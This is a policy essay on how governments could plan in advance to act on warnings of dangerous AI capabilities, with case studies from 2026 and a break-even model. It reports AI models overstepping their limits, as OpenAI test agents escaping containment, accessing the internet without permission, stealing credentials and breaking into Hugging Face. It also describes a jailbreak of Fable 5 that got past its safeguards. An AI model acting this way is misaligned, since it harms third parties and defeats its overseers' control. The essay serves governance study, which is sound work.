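# Deciding in advance how governments respond to warnings of dangerous AI capabilities

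## What a capability warning is and who receives it

A capability warning is evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into the software that banks and power grids run on, or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The evidence may come from a test, from an accident or attack, or from someone inside the company that built the model. Millions of people may already be using the model when the warning arrives, and a government may have only hours or days to respond. Some researchers therefore want governments to decide in advance which findings they will act on, what they will do and who will give the order. Since 2023 several AI developers have published promises of this kind about their own models, but governments have done much less.

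### One warning, from test to order

For a government to act on a finding, someone has to judge whether it is credible, compare it with a threshold, choose a response, put that response into a legal order and make sure the company carries it out. In June 2026, US officials went through nearly all of these steps in little more than a day.

On 9 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking, went to the public. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code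 showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon gave its warning to Anthropic. The government heard of it almost by chance, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. This may have been less accidental, however, because *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for its view of the new model.

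Officials then had to decide whether the finding was serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. The officials were not persuaded and felt that Amazon's findings were enough to prove a national security concern, according to Politico reporting summarised in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

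The threshold is the hardest step to identify in this case. Anthropic wrote afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. The closest thing to a standard came after the order, when an official told Axios that no other model on the market exceeded the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release.

On Friday 12 June officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. They gave the company 90 minutes, according to a person close to it. They then turned to export controls, the rules on what may leave the country. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required government approval before any foreign national,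 inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

### The terms

A *threshold* is a stated level of capability, risk or harm at which somebody must report or do something. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A model crosses this threshold when its coaching can give a malicious person with no relevant expertise a substantial chance (more than 10 per cent, for instance) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Karnofsky imagines that this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare.

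Nobody can directly measure whether a model has crossed the threshold, because that would require volunteers to build and release the weapon. Evaluators instead run a *capability evaluation*, a test of what a model can do. In an expensive evaluation, volunteers use the model's help to attempt laboratory steps that resemble the hardest parts of the work, with a pathogen that does not spread between people. Cheaper evaluations test the model with questions about biology. The *trigger* is the observable event or result that people agree to treat as showing that a model has crossed the threshold, such as matching a human expert's score on those questions. Answering the questions is easier than the real task, so a poor score suggests that the model is below the threshold, but a good score does not establish that the model has crossed it. Some developers therefore set the trigger early, so that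 they must act when a model comes near the threshold.

A *red line* is a threshold that no model may cross, whereas a model that crosses an ordinary threshold needs safeguards. In 2024, OpenAI's framework had both. OpenAI could not release a model rated "high" for danger until safeguards lowered the rating, and it could not further develop a model still rated "critical" with safeguards in place.

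An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated action if a model crosses a stated threshold. In Karnofsky's example, if a model can coach the weapon-maker, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) well enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or keep the model.

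A *response option* is an action that a government prepares in advance, with a named decision-maker, a legal basis and a procedure. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. It considers who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, and what powers officials would need to stop it. A response option for that case might be an order to the cloud company to shut the machines down, drafted and cleared by lawyers in advance. The June export controls hardly fit this definition, although the National Security Agency had pressed for emergency controls even before Fable's release, according to the Washington Post.

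### Warnings and incidents

An incident has already done harm, so investigators can look for victims, count losses and trace causes. A warning like Amazon's is a claim about what somebody could do next, which leaves it open to the objection that the capability is nothing new. That objection would carry little weight after a real attack. Anthropic raised it after trying Amazon's findings on other models. It reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, down to its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if the result is right, taking Fable away denied attackers very little.

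The same finding can be a warning to one party and an incident to another. Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that nobody had shown it a worrying bypass that had led to harm. But Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that the evidence was unclear, and that Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations. If the suspicion was correct, officials may have been facing an attack in progress. An incident can itself contain a warning, because small-scale harm may reveal an ability to cause far more. A near miss, an event that could have caused severe harm but did not, can also contain one.

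Lawmakers have so far dealt mainly with incidents. California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that require developers to report incidents, each with its own definition. Warnings are harder to act on, because governments have to act before the harm that would confirm them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma, because policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A false alarm is a warning that leads to action when there is no danger. A missed warning is a real danger that no trigger detects or that nobody acts on.

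### Who knows, and who can act

Developers usually know the most about their models because they train them, run the first evaluations and can see how customers use them. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable users' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. Employees may also know things their company has not published. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff can report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk go promptly to the board.

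AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, see part of this from outside. The British institute, AISI, helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the launch by attacking them. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the original safeguards and the new ones that Anthropic built after the order. Private evaluators also took part in testing before the launch, and in June a cloud company's own researchers made the decisive finding. Intelligence agencies may know who is trying to misuse a model but may be unable to reveal how they know.

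None of these bodies issued the June order. The warning reached the Treasury Secretary, and the Commerce Secretary had the power to restrict exports. Even within the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, different people were responsible for testing a model and restricting it. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers judged both the old and new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

The split exists because testing a model and stopping its sale require different things. Testing a model well takes access to it, a great deal of computing power and people who know how to draw out its best performance, and developers have all three. The power to stop a company from offering its product comes from statute, and legislatures give it to officials who must answer for its use. A developer can always withdraw its own model, and will often be the first to know that it should, but it also bears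 the cost of doing so. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a firm with duties to its shareholders cannot bear that cost alone.

Much of what governments learn therefore depends on goodwill. After the June episode, Anthropic voluntarily promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to give them expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. A government can weaken the incentive to keep such promises. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the export controls could discourage developers from being open with the government in future. Warnings may also bypass formal channels. An executive order of 2 June established a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities across federal agencies, but nine days later Amazon's chief executive delivered his warning by telephone.

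### What developers have promised

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of thresholds for its own models, along with the corresponding safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such measures are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds. A model meets the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It meets the second if it could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. The fourth covers automated research,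 and a model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of such automation.

For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but it commits only to its own plans. For known weapons, it will keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. Under its more demanding recommendation for the industry, a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

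The firmest commitments concern disclosure. Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the precautions are adequate. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report. Anthropic must obtain an outside review whenever the trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out so much that outsiders could not judge it.

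Before February 2026 the policy went further, committing Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company dropped this commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it now promises to delay a model that has passed the research threshold until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider pausing. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI preferred candour about such limits to promises that a company would not keep, but noted that the new reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

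All this gives a government little guidance about its own role. None of the four thresholds covers finding or exploiting software flaws, which was the whole issue in June. Published thresholds also differ between developers, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Even a perfect framework would leave the gap that Mengesha and colleagues identify. A developer's threshold triggers the developer's own measures, but the state's work of verifying, compelling, receiving reports and acting on them is left unspecified. An official who learns that a company's model has crossed a threshold can expect that company to add safeguards. The Future Society, an advocacy group that works on emergency preparedness, says that no US federal plan sets out what the official should do if those safeguards fail, or if another company releases an equally capable model without any.

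### Where the if-then idea came from

Mengesha and colleagues overstate Karnofsky's paper when they cite it for the claim that if-then commitments were first proposed with nation-states in mind. Karnofsky wrote that most discussion up to mid-2024 had concerned voluntary commitments by companies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls working in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop and pitch such policies. His first goal was to get developers to act urgently to reduce risk.

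States had a role early on, mostly as future enforcers. The British government put "responsible capability scaling" on the programme of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The sixteen companies that by September 2024 had promised frameworks agreed to set their thresholds with input from their home governments where appropriate. Karnofsky hoped that regulators would eventually write the commitments that had proved practical into law, and thought that international coordination would probably have to follow. Under that scheme, the developer still has to carry out the "then" part of the commitment, and the state enforces it.

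A state could also bind itself by treaty. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended in *Science* that commitments come into force when someone finds red-line capabilities in a frontier model. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* turns this recommendation into a proposed treaty between governments. According to the paper, once the most powerful countries had signed, each would have its own reasons to check that the others complied and that nobody was building uncontrollable AI elsewhere.

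## How governments handled three AI warnings in 2026

Between April and July 2026 the US government received three serious warnings about AI models that could break into computer systems, and it had no agreed response to any of them. In April officials held a private meeting. In June they forced two models offline within about a day, and in July they mostly watched while two companies investigated a break-in.

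### April: a private meeting with bank chiefs

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. In the company's own tests, the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, writes in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, that one flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic had briefed senior federal officials privately before the announcement. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a small group of companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

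That same day the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). They arranged the meeting at short notice, but many of the executives were already in Washington for a meeting of their trade association. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend.

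Anthropic was already holding the model back, so Bessent and Powell did not need a legal order. Three days later Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox News that the company had agreed to withhold it until officials had "figured everything out". The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major lenders that day, and the Bank of England was reportedly planning its own meeting.

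Shah objects that the Washington meeting produced no rules, no written record and no public statement. The bank chiefs heard a warning from the country's two most senior financial regulators, but nobody told them what they had to do about it. If one of the five banks is later attacked through a flaw of the kind Mythos finds, shareholders might sue the directors, because Delaware courts expect a board to act on red flags about the company's central risks. No court has yet decided whether a private warning from the Treasury Secretary counts as a red flag. Investors might also complain that the bank's public filings left out a material risk, or a plaintiff might argue that its security was unreasonable given what its chief had heard. In each case, the lawyers would have to rely on attendees' memories to establish what was said at the meeting.

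Shah wants the financial regulators and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which leads federal civilian cyber defence, to issue joint guidance with four parts:

- **When to call a meeting.** The agencies would need a credible technical assessment that a model is materially better than earlier tools at finding or exploiting flaws. They would also need evidence that it has worked on software that the institutions use, and would have to judge that their ordinary supervisory channels are inadequate.
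- **Who must come.** The most senior executive of each institution would attend in person. The list would cover at least the systemically important banks and other financial institutions, and major energy and healthcare organisations that the agencies select.
- **What the agencies write down.** They would send every attendee a written summary within a fixed period, and could keep it confidential.
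- **What the attendees do next.** Each would pass the summary to the board's risk committee, document its own analysis and include the findings in its regular assessment of cyber risk.

Officials may prefer to leave no record, since courts can demand documents and a written warning can limit what a regulator does next time. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own accounts of the meeting, and the agencies cannot correct accounts they never see. This is a good argument for the written summary, but the case for the whole procedure is less certain because it rests mainly on lawsuits that nobody has brought. The guidance would also bind the government very little, since officials could decline to call a meeting when the conditions were met or call one when they were not. A bank would have to show that it had considered the warning, but it still would not know which flaws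 to fix or by when.

### June: export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June order grew partly out of Glasswing. In the spring the administration approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, that would also get access to Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls at this point, roughly two weeks before it used them. A source close to Anthropic said in the same article that Anthropic had cut off the South Korean company without any such threat.

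The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June also set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government a new model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Federal agencies had until August to create a formal process for assessing what models could do in cyberattacks. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, before that process existed. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release, while administration officials say the company failed to "honor" the executive order.

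Amazon's warning reached the White House on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much notice the company received. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received the 90-minute ultimatum in a 1 p.m. call, with no details beyond a mention of a "national security threat". By that account, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., and nearly three hours of argument followed before Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived.

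Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Unlike with most new rules, the bureau does not have to consult the public first. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the decision and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences.

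The stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to a Reuters report in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence but did not include the facts behind that judgement. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and wrote that the requirement would last "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

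#### Why every user lost access

American export law has a deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick's order therefore applied to a French customer in Paris, a French engineer on a work visa in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It exempted US citizens and permanent residents, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were exempt.

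Checking passports at login would not have solved the problem, because many people use Claude through other companies' software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that internal tools and automated agents may send requests to a model on behalf of foreign employees or contractors. To obey the order while keeping its American users, Anthropic would have had to know who was behind each request.

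The shutdown also hurt defenders. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 three days after receiving it. Nolan reported that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 until it was shut off.

#### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, said that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that Amodei refused either to fix the fault or to withdraw the model, and that the government imposed the controls reluctantly. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused access. Anthropic's earlier publicity, which called Mythos too dangerous for general release, also counted against it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus,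 who thought that the company had written the government's legal case for it.

A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. In its statement that evening, Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

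On the narrow technical question, the public evidence favours Anthropic. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred them to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers had praised Fable's safeguards. Officials may have had intelligence about foreign users that they could not discuss, in which case the jailbreak was only part of their reason. Lutnick's stated reason, foreign military intelligence, would fit that explanation.

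#### Eighteen days to the end of the order

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. On 18 June, six days into the order, four House members who follow AI closely, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick a list of questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked when the department had first raised its concerns with the developer, whether other public models had the same capability, and who could restore access and on what criteria.

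The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic now needed to know only which organisation a user belonged to, not the user's nationality. The restrictions on Fable stayed in force.

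On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. As reported, those promises contain no figures or dates, so the two sides could easily disagree about whether Anthropic had kept them.

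Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier as a technical fix. It blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

The order affected other developers too. One person told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would want to defy the White House. By the end of the month, OpenAI had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite optimal.

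### July: OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

The next episode began inside OpenAI and involved two models, a version of GPT-5.6 and an unreleased research system. The company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. OpenAI later concluded that the research system had done most of the damage.

The first signs came weeks before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw agents, models that carry out a series of steps on their own, accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents. The employees on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledged in August that some of these signs could have led it to respond earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*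 (2026).

Around 9 July the models began to break out of the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*). Hugging Face's own staff detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not know which model was responsible.

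OpenAI did not know either. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the effects of the attack. It found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July, at least nine days after the escape began, and started to cancel the passwords and keys that its agents had taken. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel more. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

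OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. A week later it disclosed that the models had also broken into accounts on other companies' services. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice the attack until after the FBI knew of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Even if that is right, the FBI may not have known at that point whose models were involved.

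The federal government issued no order. According to a White House official cited in Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were troubled that the company had apparently failed to detect the activity as it happened. In late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

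Officials had to ask because the law may not have required OpenAI to tell them anything. Covino and colleagues found no federal requirement to report incidents involving a developer's internal models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that these cover the break-in. Three of the four categories of incident in those laws require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but only if the incident also shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company might have to investigate for weeks to determine this, and Arnold and Llerena object that it is not required to report the incident until it has done so.

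The framework for powerful models that the White House was preparing did not close this gap. The final text, which the White House showed to companies in early August, had no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The only limits on OpenAI in these weeks were ones it set itself. It paused some work and delayed its next model, Astra, which it had released by early September.

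### What a plan would have changed

| | Trigger | Time to decision | Tool | Terms for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **April** | Anthropic's own test results | Meeting on the day of the public announcement | Private briefing, with no legal order | None |
| **June** | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | About one day | Export licence requirement for two models | None at first; lifted after 18 days in return for three promises |
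| **July** | A completed break-in | No federal order | Briefings, letters and a state subpoena | None; OpenAI decided when to resume |

No government had chosen any of these triggers in advance. A written trigger would have given officials something to compare Amazon's finding with in June, but it would have had to cover failed safeguards. The standard an official offered afterwards, that any model at Mythos level must go through the government, does not cover them. The government already knew how capable the underlying model was when Fable came out. The dispute was about how much of that capability one jailbreak released. To judge that, officials would have needed an agreed scale of severity and somebody to apply it. Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only after the order.

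A plan would probably not have sped up the June decision, and might have slowed it by requiring CAISI to reproduce the finding before Lutnick signed anything. Whether a delay of a day or two would have been safe depends on whether attackers were already using the jailbreak, which remains unclear. In July the government lost time because OpenAI took at least nine days to find out what its models had done. A duty to report would have helped only after that.

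The April meeting suited its purpose fairly well, because companies can protect themselves if they hear about a danger early. Its main defect was that it reached only a few banks, even though hospitals and power companies run much of the same software. Shah's procedure would have corrected that and left a record.

The export controls were much better suited to the earlier worry about the Korean company than to the jailbreak. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, and Lutnick's letter let Anthropic keep serving Americans if it could identify them. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not do so. With some preparation, officials could have had the 26 June measure ready on 12 June, and let named organisations keep Mythos 5 while Anthropic repaired Fable. But planning could not have given officials a legal power they lacked, and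 Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether a company exports anything when it lets a foreigner use a model that stays on its own servers.

A similar order would not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI had already restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request and the research model had no outside users. Both models caused the damage during a test inside the company.

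The terms for ending the June order would have been the easiest thing for officials to improve. Lutnick could have written that the licence requirement for Fable would lapse once CAISI confirmed that Amazon's technique no longer worked. Anthropic would then have known what to fix, and Congress would have had an answer to its questions. For a meeting like the one in April, officials could similarly set a date for the banks to report back.

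Other problems would have remained under any plan. The administration and Anthropic had been fighting since the winter over the military's use of Claude, and each had reasons to doubt what the other said about a jailbreak. The executive order of 2 June already gave them a procedure of sorts, and within two weeks they were arguing about whether Anthropic had followed it. In the July case, the alert of 27 June did reach OpenAI employees who could have stopped the test, and they judged that it could continue. They might have decided differently under a rule that any unauthorised use of the internet ends a test, but OpenAI's own staff would have had to apply that rule, two weeks before anyone in government had heard of the problem.

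## Why governments gain from deciding in advance, and what can go wrong

Planning a response to a dangerous AI model takes officials time and political effort, and they may never need the plan. If they do need it, it will leave them less freedom to decide on the day. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) still urges the US government to write formal plans for particular AI emergencies, choose the triggers that would activate them, hold regular drills and settle which agency does what. At least five arguments support that advice, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

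### Five reasons to decide early

The most obvious gain is time. Officials can do most of the work of finding the legal power, agreeing who signs the order and arranging the money before they know the details of the emergency. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of Britain's response to swine flu, found that the national plan had already settled many decisions in principle so that ministers could act quickly. Suppliers can prepare too. In the UK Vaccine Industry Group's *H1N1 (Swine flu) Response Review*, manufacturers praised the government's advance purchase agreements for avoiding complex negotiations under intense pressure. The manufacturers had a commercial interest in such agreements, but their point about timing is reasonable.

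Officials may also judge better before a crisis than during one. Hine observed that governments short of information in an emergency tend to assume the worst case and spend accordingly. They could instead plan for the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change the plan if necessary. Hine wanted ministers to choose deliberately between the two approaches, and did not say that either was always right.

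Governments can also do too little, or do something irrelevant. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), the online companion to a book that calls for a halt to frontier AI development, gives the example of Iraq. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States went on to overthrow the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some American officials already wanted to do that and used the attacks as an excuse. If people with a plan ready are more likely to get their way after a shock, a government should have a good plan ready. Iraq is only one case, though, and it shows that it matters who writes the plan.

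A third argument is that deciding in advance helps officials resist lobbying. An order to withdraw a model costs one company a lot of money at once, while the people it protects may not know they are at risk. The company therefore has a strong reason to press for delay, and hardly anyone presses for action. If the rule predates the dispute, the official can point to it, and legislators will have written it without knowing which company it would hurt. Bank regulators made this argument to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that they valued the rules on closing failing banks partly because these helped state officials act despite "significant pressure to forbear".

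Firms gain from predictability because a developer that knows which finding will lead to which order can prepare for it. For example, if Anthropic had known before June that an order could depend on its users' nationality, it might have built a way to check it. Bank regulators told GAO that fixed rules had made agencies more consistent with one another and created shared expectations about how the agencies would treat a weakening bank.

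Finally, deciding in advance could help a government that asks a rival to restrain its AI companies, because it has to convince the rival that it would restrain its own. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and public agencies would file their if-then plans before a crisis. Each would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside, and might forfeit a bond if it failed to act on its own trigger. Such a bond would be hard to collect from a foreign state, so governments would have to rely more on reputation.

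Mengesha supports the case for shared expectations with experiments on climate cooperation. Players had to contribute to a common effort to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay or what would follow if they crossed it, even among players who wanted to cooperate. A published plan can reduce doubt about what another country will do, but not about where the danger starts. This argument has the least direct evidence of the five.

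### A break-even calculation

How much the saved time is worth depends on how fast a response loses its effect. Let p be the chance that a warning is true, L the loss if it is true and nobody acts, C the cost of acting, and e the share of the loss that action would avert. Acting pays when

p × e × L > C

The break-even chance, above which a government should act, is therefore C/(eL).

Delay reduces e. Suppose an immediate response would avert 80 per cent of the loss, and each day's delay reduces this share by about a tenth, so that after t days e = 0.8 × exp(−0.1t). Let L be 100 and C be 2, in any unit. These numbers are invented, and real ones could be very different.

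| Day of action | Share of loss averted | Break-even chance | Net gain if p = 10% | Net gain if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 2.8% | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 49% | 4.1% | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 29% | 6.8% | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 15 | 18% | 11.2% | −0.2 | −1.1 |

At a 10 per cent chance, the net gain from acting falls from 5.2 on day 1 to 0.9 on day 10, and after about two weeks there is no net gain. At a 5 per cent chance, a government should act if it can do so on day 1, but not if it needs ten days. Preparation therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence, as well as speeding up decisions that a government would have made anyway.

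The drawback of acting on weaker evidence is more false alarms. A government that acts on every warning with a 5 per cent chance of being true will be wrong 19 times out of 20. The model assigns a loss of 2 to each of those mistakes but leaves out their effect on later decisions. People remember false alarms, and Mengesha argues that they erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards. After several false alarms, officials may ignore a true warning.

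In the model, waiting briefly for a test is sometimes better than acting at once. Suppose that testers could establish for certain, by day 2, whether a warning with a 10 per cent chance of being true was real. The government would then incur C only when the danger was real, and its expected gain would be 0.1 × (65.5 − 2), or about 6.3, compared with 5.2 from acting on day 1 without a test. If the result did not arrive until day 4, the advantage would disappear. With these numbers, a good plan would start with a quick test and set a deadline for it.

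The model's most serious weakness is that nobody knows p. Forecasters can estimate the chance of a flood from decades of measurements, but there is no comparable record of which AI warnings turned out to be true. One expert might put the chance at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, which fall on opposite sides of every break-even figure in the table. They could use the calculation to identify what they disagree about, but it wouldn't tell them which estimate is right.

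The model also assumes that one person bears all the costs and gets all the benefits. When officials order a company to withdraw an AI model, the company and its customers bear most of C, while the officials may be blamed if they ignore a warning that proves true. That could make officials too willing to act, though they might be too reluctant if the harm would fall mainly on other countries.

Finally, e may not decline smoothly. An order to withdraw a model does very little once somebody has stolen its weights and published them. Even a response on day 1 could then be too late, and the only useful plan would be one that protected the weights beforehand.

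### Cash before a flood

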